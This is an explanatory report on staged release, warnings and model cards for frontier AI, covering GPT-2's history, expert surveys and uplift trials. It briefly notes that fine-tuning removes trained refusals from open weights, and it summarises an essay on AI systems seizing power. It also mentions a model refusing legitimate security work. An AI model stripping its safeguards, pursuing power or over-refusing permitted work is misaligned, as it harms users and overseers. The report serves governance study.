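# Staged release, usage warnings and model cards in the deployment of frontier AI

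## What staged release, warnings and model cards are, and what each is meant to achieve

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers rely on three practices when they release such models. In a staged release, sometimes called a staggered release, the developer gives access in steps instead of to everyone at once. Developers use warnings to tell people what the model gets wrong or what they may not do with it. A model card, or the longer system card, is a published document that describes the model's purpose, test results and known limits.

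Developers hope to reduce harm from misuse, such as someone using a model to write malicious software, and from honest mistakes, such as a patient following wrong medical advice. Staged release, warnings and model cards are each meant to reduce harm indirectly, through a series of steps, any of which can fail. A study that tests one step, such as whether users notice a warning, therefore doesn't show whether the others work.

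All three practices appear in *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups. The advice depends on a model's capability and how the developer releases it. The guidance's website lists four release types: closed development, research release, restricted access through the developer's own service, and open access. Partnership on AI advises developers planning a phased rollout to select their current stage and return to the guidance as their plans progress. For a frontier model offered through the developer's own service, it recommends trying the model in limited settings before full deployment, publishing terms of use that prohibit harmful applications, checking users' identity or eligibility, and reporting test results and limitations. It qualifies its advice on limited release,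 which it calls "an emerging and less-explored guardrail".

### Using a model and holding its weights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To get an answer, somebody has to run a computation on the weights, and it matters a great deal whose machines they use.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights. The user types into a website or app, or sends requests from other software through an application programming interface (API), and receives only the output. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computer or a rented one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of API access and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open weights.

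A developer keeps considerable control over a model while it alone hosts the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads.

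Safeguards are harder to maintain once a model's weights are released. Many hosted models sit behind a safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or redirects the risky ones. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the classifier. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the released weights, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training (fine-tuning) on a small number of harmful examples can undo them. A host can also fix a fault for every user by changing its own servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update, which people may not install.

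Staged release depends on the fact that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo that decision. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated ones will find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere.

### How developers stage access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual classification of release options, a scale of six levels from closed to open. The examples below are Solaiman's. The last column follows from whether the developer hosts the model or users hold their own copy.

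| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Depends on the stage |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's interface | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
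| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

The second row, staged release, is an odd fit because it describes a move between levels, or a widening of access within one, while the other rows describe fixed states. Solaiman sorted systems by how their developers first released them, and acknowledged that GPT-2 might by now count as downloadable. With either a hosted or a downloadable model, the developer can also restrict access to selected people, known as gating, or open the model to the public. Gating works better for hosted models, because a researcher who has received the weights can pass them on.

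The scale ranks releases by what a developer makes available, which is not quite the same as what people can use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) found that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model of the time, on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, even with the weights compressed to half their original precision. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the developer does not control the cost barrier and cannot raise it again if the model turns out to be dangerous.

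A developer can stage a release in several ways, and often combines them. It can stage by model size, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in four sizes, from small to large, over nine months in 2019. Staging by users is now more common. A limited preview admits only chosen organisations, and general release follows when any customer may use the model. Some developers also run trusted access, a standing programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a current example of a tiered offer. Staging by feature keeps a particular function back while the rest of the model goes out. Staging by safeguards lets everyone use the model, but under different restrictions. Solaiman gives the simple example of a cap on the number of outputs, which the host can adjust for users whose applications it has cleared as safe.

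The remaining form of staged release, in which the developer offers a hosted service before publishing the weights, is the only one that ends in an irreversible step. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence in which the developer opens an API to trusted partners or the public, looks for dangerous capabilities, perhaps trains the model further for safety, and publishes the weights only if confident that the systemic risk is minimal.

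Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 combined several of these approaches. The Chinese company had trained the model to find security flaws in software, a dual-use skill because attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of testing and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that it reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Z.ai then broadened access and offered an API before releasing the weights, after which it conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and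 Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of security exploits. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework, and the sequence of events alone does not show that the two-week delay prevented any harm.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also includes phased access among its examples of safety mitigations. *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes how a developer would start with API access for registered users and widen it after successful monitoring.

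Staged release is meant to give the developer more time to watch for vulnerabilities and to limit the damage they do by keeping the number of users small at first. Gipiškis and colleagues give both reasons for releasing a system gradually. Four things have to happen for staging to reduce harm.

1. The model stays with the people chosen for the early stage. Success means no leaked weights and no shared logins. It is not a given: in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.
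2. Somebody uses the time. Testers find faults in the model, and defenders repair the weaknesses that it could help attackers exploit. The outcome to look for is a number of faults found and software flaws patched before the next stage, over and above what would have happened anyway.
3. The developer acts on the findings. One should be able to point to a safeguard it changed, or a stage it postponed or cancelled, because of something learned in the stage before.
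4. Less misuse follows than a release to everyone at once would have brought. Here the outcome is fewer or milder incidents, measured against a credible comparison.

The fourth step is by far the hardest to observe, because nobody sees a release that did not happen. The step also depends on other companies. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if a competitor releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious actors can use that one instead.

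### Two kinds of warning

A disclaimer describes a model's limits to honest users, for instance that it can make mistakes. It is meant to prevent overreliance, which is accepting the model's output when it is wrong. A deterrent warning is aimed at people who want to misuse the model, and states that an act is forbidden, harmful or monitored. Both can appear on the same screen, but they fail for different reasons.

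The most formal warning is the usage policy, the developer's published rules on what its models may not be used for. It is meant mainly to deter misuse. Partnership on AI recommends "additional steps" to make sure that users read and understand the terms. For downloadable models, a licence serves the same purpose. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both came with licences that forbid certain uses, but Solaiman notes that such terms are hard to enforce when the owner cannot monitor how people use the model.

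Disclaimers more often appear on the screen, as a permanent line near the text box or a pop-up shown only for certain topics. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of elections, where a pop-up can link users who ask about voting to accurate, current information. They add that pop-ups interrupt people's work, so services should use them only where the information is worth the distraction.

A warning can also be part of a chat reply. A familiar example is a statement that the system is an AI language model, along with caveats. To deter misuse, a developer can write a fixed response to high-risk requests, which might say that the request breaks the rules. Solaiman warns that deciding which topics trigger this response is a value judgement, and that scripted responses can stop a model from discussing whole communities.

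Developers send account notices to particular customers in response to how those customers have used the service. A notice might say that recent activity appears to break the usage policy and that the customer may lose access. Account notices are the most credible deterrent among these warnings because the developer can carry out the threat. They work only when the developer hosts the model and requires users to have accounts, so developers of open-weight models cannot use them.

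Wherever a warning appears, it can reduce harm only if people see it, believe it and act on it. The outcomes that would show success differ between the two kinds of warning.

| Step | Disclaimer | Deterrent warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen | Users can recall the notice and what it covered | Would-be misusers read it before they act |
| Believed | Users' estimate of how often the model errs moves closer to the true rate | Readers expect detection or a penalty, or accept that the act is wrong |
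| Acted on | Users reject more wrong answers and still accept the right ones | Readers give up the attempt |
| Harm falls | Fewer bad decisions | Fewer harmful acts, whatever tool people use |

Both columns of the third row should be read with care. A disclaimer that makes people distrust everything replaces overreliance with the opposite error. A deterrent warning can also appear to work when it does not. If prohibited requests fall after a warning, some senders may have given up, while others may have reworded their requests or switched to a different model. A developer may have trouble telling these apart from its own logs alone.

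### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages under nine headings to accompany each released model. The paper was concerned with unequal performance rather than misuse. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition and similar systems made far more errors for some groups of people than for others, but they found this only after the systems were in use. Buyers had no document where they could check this beforehand. The paper includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

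| Heading | What the card should state | In the smile detector's card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting; results only for age and gender |
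| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise the basic distribution over groups | The training portion of CelebA |
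| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor singly and for combinations | Many older men wrongly classed as smiling |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life and safety, possible harms, mitigations | Public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and gaps in the testing | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded as binary |

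The out-of-scope entry in a model card is a kind of warning, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the labels on food and toys. The main part of their proposal, though, is the quantitative analysis, with results broken down by group, because a model with a good average result can still fail badly for one group, such as older men.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that many kinds of people would read model cards, including engineers, software buyers, policymakers and those affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than those affected. A more serious weakness, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged, is that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought standards were unlikely to prevent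 misleading cards, at least in the near term, and wanted outside audits as well.

A system card describes the whole product rather than the model alone. University of Göttingen's *AI Usage Cards vs System Cards* lists its contents as the model, the instructions and policies around it, the interface, filters, safety controls and monitoring. The difference matters when a product contains more than one model. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, OpenAI's GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chose between them and smaller fallback models, so a card for any one of these would have described a component that few users encountered on its own. Companies use the term differently, and Anthropic's system cards focus more on the model's capabilities and safety tests.

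System cards have also grown, often to hundreds of pages, and now focus more on misuse and dangerous capabilities. Some discuss the decision to release. This changes the card's function, because Mitchell and colleagues expected a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks. Newer demands depart further from the 2018 headings. For example, Tse and colleagues want cards to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether the developer monitors that reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains.

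A model card reduces harm only if it is accurate and people read it and use it when making decisions. Outsiders can test its accuracy by repeating the measurements to see if they get similar results, and by checking that no serious risk is missing. Download counts are weak evidence that decision-makers have read the card; better evidence would be that they can correctly state what the model is unsuited for. They have used the card if it changes what they decide, such as when a hospital declines to buy the model, a software company adds a human check, or a regulator asks for another test. The intended outcome is fewer failures of the kind the card described.

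A model card can be useful even if no outsider reads it. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, and it showed that the first version had performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better. They suggested that if a card had been a standard part of the launch, the team might have caught the problem earlier, because filling in the card would have required the test. Evidence of this benefit would be a fault that the developer found while preparing the card and fixed before release.

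## Arguments for and against staging access, and how experts rate it

The two main arguments for staging access are that it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same model, and that a small group of early users reveals problems while few people can be hurt. Both are plausible, and the two worked examples below use simple arithmetic with invented numbers to show when they hold.

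### A head start for defenders

This argument applies best to dual-use abilities such as finding flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the project's explicit goal as helping defenders get ahead of the model's offensive potential before less responsible actors had anything equivalent.

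Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers can't find them without such a model. Each month, defenders repair a fixed share *r* of the flaws that remain, so after *t* months they have repaired 1,000 × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*) of them. If defenders get the model eight months before attackers do, they repair about 337 flaws in that time at a rate of 5% a month, and about 832 at 20% a month.

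| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Closed after 3 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 143 | 337 | 460 |
| 10% | 271 | 570 | 718 |
| 20% | 488 | 832 | 931 |

The value of the lead depends on how quickly flaws are repaired. Three months at a 20% repair rate fixes more flaws than a year at 5%. A developer that wants more from a preview may therefore do better to help its partners write, test and install patches than to lengthen the preview.

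The example overstates the benefit of staging in a few ways. If defenders would have repaired 2% of the flaws a month without the new model, they would have fixed 149 of the 337 anyway, and early access accounts for only about 190. New software also brings new flaws. An attacker may need only one flaw, and even in the faster case 168 are still open when the lead ends.

### Learning from early use

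In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including deploying powerful models in stages. Many of those who commented on staged deployment thought it could reveal real-world effects on a small scale and leave time to adapt safeguards. Several added that software companies and other industries already work this way.

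How much a developer learns from a preview depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves a certain kind of misuse and the preview consists of 2,000 sessions. The chance of even one case is about 2%, or 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^2,000. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the developer would need roughly 300,000 sessions, and somebody would still have to recognise the misuse in the logs. Ten million sessions after general release would include about 100 cases.

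Even 2% is an overestimate, because the developer chose the early users for being trustworthy. If they attempt the misuse a tenth as often as the public does, the chance of seeing it falls to 0.2%.

By the same arithmetic, a more common fault, occurring in one session in 500, has a 98% chance of turning up in those 2,000 sessions. A preview is therefore a good way to discover that a model often deletes the wrong files or refuses legitimate security work. Developers do better to pay testers to attempt rare and deliberate misuse, which a preview is likely to miss.

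### Objections and replies

Several of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues pointed out that people who plan serious misuse can wait for general release. This greatly weakens the argument from learning, because the preview then yields no evidence about the people who worry the developer most. It weakens the head-start argument much less, because that argument already assumes attackers come later and depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Waiting also doesn't help attackers if the developer never opens the riskiest functions to the public, as under trusted access.

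Other harms appear only at scale, or only among more varied users. A trial with a few hundred companies would not reveal what happens to public debate when millions of people use a model to write political comments. A developer can add intermediate stages, and 300,000 sessions will reveal things that 2,000 do not. But a harm that exists only under mass use cannot be observed before mass use begins, so staging offers little more than the chance to stop the release partway.

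A preview that finds no misuse may also reassure people falsely. Zero cases in 2,000 sessions is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one in 670, which is 150 times the rate in the example above. A developer can address this by publishing the number of sessions, what kind of people took part and the lowest rate of misuse the preview could have detected. This objection is about how people interpret the result, so it doesn't count against staging itself. Still, a developer that wants to launch has an obvious motive to treat a lack of detected misuse as evidence that the model is safe.

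The strongest objection to staging, raised by Gipiškis and colleagues, is that misusers can turn to another developer's equally capable model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed sharply. Some open releases were approaching the frontier in tests of cyber ability, although closed models kept an advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit flaws.

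Staging gives defenders a head start only until a rival's equivalent model appears. In the worked example, if that happens after three months instead of eight, defenders will have closed 143 flaws at the slower rate, or 488 at the faster one. That is fewer than they would have closed in eight months, but staging is pointless only if an equivalent model already exists on the day of release.

Developers who rely on this argument need to show that the other model is equivalent, and the evidence can be thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with an early version of the company's Beam model and some with another developer's Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier.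 A trial that small can easily miss a real difference. Also, if every developer releases early because a rival is about to, everyone loses the head start.

Staging is also less useful if the developer intends to publish the weights eventually, as some experts in the 2024 survey noted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of openness, recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. A developer following this advice would decide at the last stage whether to publish the weights, instead of publishing them on a scheduled date.

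RUSI accepts that there are reasonable grounds for tiered access, such as giving vetted experts versions with fewer guardrails, but it questions how accountable the process is, including who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those excluded can do about it. Being named a trusted partner may also be worth money. Exclusion can defeat its purpose if users switch to models they run themselves, because the developer can no longer monitor them or cut them off. RUSI expects countries shut out of American models to rely more on open-weight ones, and gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. These are reasons to publish the criteria and widen access quickly, but they do not show that everyone should get access on the first day.

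*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, goes further. Its main concern is that AI systems could seize power, either for themselves or for a small group. It argues that a company uses a new model internally for AI research before releasing it, and that the model helps build a stronger successor and shapes its goals. The dangerous step has therefore already happened inside the company by the time anyone tests the successor for public release. The essay adds that each delay widens the gap between the AI available to the company and the AI available to everyone else. As a result, society understands the technology less well, fewer people can use it for defence or safety research, and power becomes more concentrated. The author thinks that giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release.

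The author tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows its own development and internal use. The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term (weeks to months), but considers its effect less clear over one to five years and likely to be harmful beyond that. The author also says that public release has a large downside because it helps other companies speed up their AI research.

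How convincing this argument is depends on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is, and on that question the essay relies on a scenario rather than observations. If the scenario is right, the argument is strong against long delays but much weaker against a preview of a few weeks. The author agrees with supporters of staging about near-term misuse.

A July 2026 post titled *Proposal* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about public understanding. It recommends making a limited first release standard practice, partly because Project Glasswing gave the public advance notice of a sharp rise in cyber ability. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, so people could read about the model without being able to try it. The two positions can be reconciled because the publicity came from the system card and the announcement, and a developer could publish both without restricting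 access.

Finally, staging may add little if a developer's other safeguards are strong. Stein-Perlman argues this in the post *Staged release*, and also complains that the term has become vague since GPT-2. A narrow first release seems superfluous if the developer's tests bring out any dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin in case the tests missed something, its safeguards resist attempts to get round them, and it monitors requests and fine-tuning data for misuse. But Stein-Perlman added that no developer seemed to be doing all of this very well.

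The post's second reason for doubt is that few releases advance the frontier by much, so there is little need to phase in their capabilities. Stein-Perlman expected that need to grow once even fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. The reason applies less well to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic judged its cyber abilities too advanced for broad release. The objection therefore holds for a developer with excellent safeguards and a modest new model, but is weaker if either is missing.

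Stein-Perlman asks only that developers first release a frontier model without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, or admit so few untrusted users that staff can watch them closely. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. One reader replied that users normally build their own, so a developer would have trouble withholding it. Another answered that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service can prevent some kinds of scaffolding, at least for a short period of checking.

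### How much the model adds for a misuser

Staged release prevents harm only to the extent that the withheld model would have helped people cause it. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to work out the procedures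 without instruction and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the procedures, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

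So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

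Keeping novices from using mid-2025 models would probably have prevented few completed projects of this kind, though the trial cannot rule out that access doubled their number. A real misuser would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not. However, the models are now well over a year old, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps people with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

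A study of computer-based tasks gave a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On one set of long-form virology questions, AI made no real difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares this study and the laboratory trial with earlier studies, several of which had 30 participants or fewer and found no significant uplift.

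A novice in a laboratory needs practical skill as well as good advice, and a chatbot supplies only the advice. Someone attacking software faces no such barrier, since the model can write the code and, with the right tools, run it. Staged access should therefore prevent more harm in cybersecurity than in biology at the same level of model ability, but the biology trials cannot confirm this.

Timing is another difficulty. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, during which companies launched four new frontier models. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model. Developers could release hosted models before a trial is finished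 and tighten the safeguards if it found a problem. This works only if the release is reversible, so it is also an argument for holding back the weights until the results are in.

### What the expert surveys found

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices in the spring of that year, and 51 replied. One statement was that developers should deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few applications and users and scaling up as confidence in the model's safety grows. Respondents rated their agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

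Of the 51 respondents, 25 strongly agreed with staged deployment, 22 somewhat agreed, two were neutral and two strongly disagreed. That is 92.2% in favour, which is less impressive when compared with the other items on the list.

| Practice | Strongly agree | Agree in total | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks before deployment | 92.2% | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Restrict who can use a model, and how | 82.4% | 98.0% | 1.80 |
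| Deploy in stages | 49.0% | 92.2% | 1.33 |
| Publish weights only if shown to be safe | 56.9% | 84.3% | 1.25 |
| Strongly consider API access only | 45.1% | 76.5% | 1.19 |
| Avoid large jumps in capability | 21.6% | 56.8% | 0.64 |

Staged deployment ranked 34th of the 50 practices, slightly below the average score of 1.39. Nearly everyone favoured it, but less strongly than they favoured testing a model or restricting its use. The 25 staff of AI companies gave it an average of 1.32, the 11 academics 1.45 and the 11 people from civil society 1.27. These differences are far too small to be meaningful in groups of this size.

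In the 2024 survey, Uuk and colleagues asked more specifically whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public health and safety, including biological and chemical ones. Their definition of staging included a period of API access before any release of the weights. They approached 303 experts, and a quarter completed the survey. Uuk and colleagues used the ratings and the experts' own top-ten lists to choose eight priority measures, and staging was not among them. The leading measures were incident reporting, outside audits before deployment and risk assessments. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so doubts about feasibility are unlikely to explain why staging was not chosen.

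These ratings show which measures informed people thought worth taking, and roughly in what order. The surveys also collected useful objections, several of which appear above. The ratings do not show how much harm staging prevents, since someone can agree that developers should stage their releases just because it seems cheap and prudent. Uuk and colleagues did ask about effects, but told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. Voluntary staging on terms the developer sets is very different, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. Both surveys also used hand-picked samples and predate Mythos Preview.

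One study has directly tested how well experts judge questions of this sort. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial before it was known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%. The 17 virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off with 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The experts who rated staged deployment have had no comparable result to check their ratings against.

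## Records of staged releases from GPT-2 in 2019 to video generators in 2025

Developers have staged releases since at least 2019, so the expert opinions can be compared with a historical record. That record is detailed for GPT-2, which OpenAI documented thoroughly, but includes little more than dates for the leaks of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a small version and withheld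 the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted the term staged release, and explained that the gaps between releases would give people time to study the models and evaluate each stage's effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, gives the dates of the four releases. The credibility scores in the last column come from a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University.

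| Parameters | First announced as | Weights published in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 117 million | 14 February | – |
| 355 million | 345 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 762 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 November | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave outside partners the two largest GPT-2 models before releasing them to the public. By August 2019, it had four research partners and had written a legal agreement for sharing models.

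The Cornell researchers measured how believable people found the model's text. In an earlier test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the better samples, as a propagandist would. In August OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November it had the scores in the table, and the small gain from the third model to the fourth (0.19 points) made it more inclined to release the last one. But a developer that compares each model only with the last one it published can approve every step, even if the steps add up to a large change. From the second model to the fourth, the score rose by 0.84 points.

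OpenAI also tried to build a detector for GPT-2's text. The final version caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector working alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because people write most text. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human articles, so 84% of the articles it flags will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about 9%.

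Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. They did not find any extremists who had used the model this way. A University of Oregon team worked on tests for bias. OpenAI ran its own limited checks for gender, racial and religious bias, and used the results in a model card that followed the format of Mitchell and colleagues.

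OpenAI's staff meanwhile looked for misuse. They found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. *Release Strategies* adds that the best-resourced attackers, such as groups working for governments, are also the hardest to observe.

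In August OpenAI had said that malicious use of the third model or a partner's findings might change its plans. Neither did, and it released the fourth model roughly on schedule. Although other developers had released larger language models since August, OpenAI wrote that it kept to its schedule partly to give others an example of a complete staged release.

### Outsiders copy GPT-2

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first. By August 2019, it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced it.

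Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to announce a copy of GPT-2 publicly. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May 2019, and €600 to €800 of personal spending. Google provided the expensive processors for free through a research programme. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but then decided against it. Leahy explained in an *Addendum* that the copy was weaker than the original, but it might have saved someone else computing time in building a better one.

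In late August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They had no previous experience with language models. Google again supplied the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard texts they tried. They argued that withholding a model so easy to copy offered little protection, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

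Staging therefore kept a downloadable model of this size from the public for about six months, not the nearly nine that OpenAI's dates suggest. Staging also prompted the students to rebuild the training data that OpenAI withheld. People were still downloading that dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

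The six months depended on restraint as well as cost, because several groups had the means to publish sooner and chose not to. The company Hugging Face declined to release a large GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their own model, Grover. This norm held for a while among a small number of researchers, but it would have been harder to maintain once the cost of training fell. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes software that trains the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for that price.

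### Whether the fear of GPT-2 was justified

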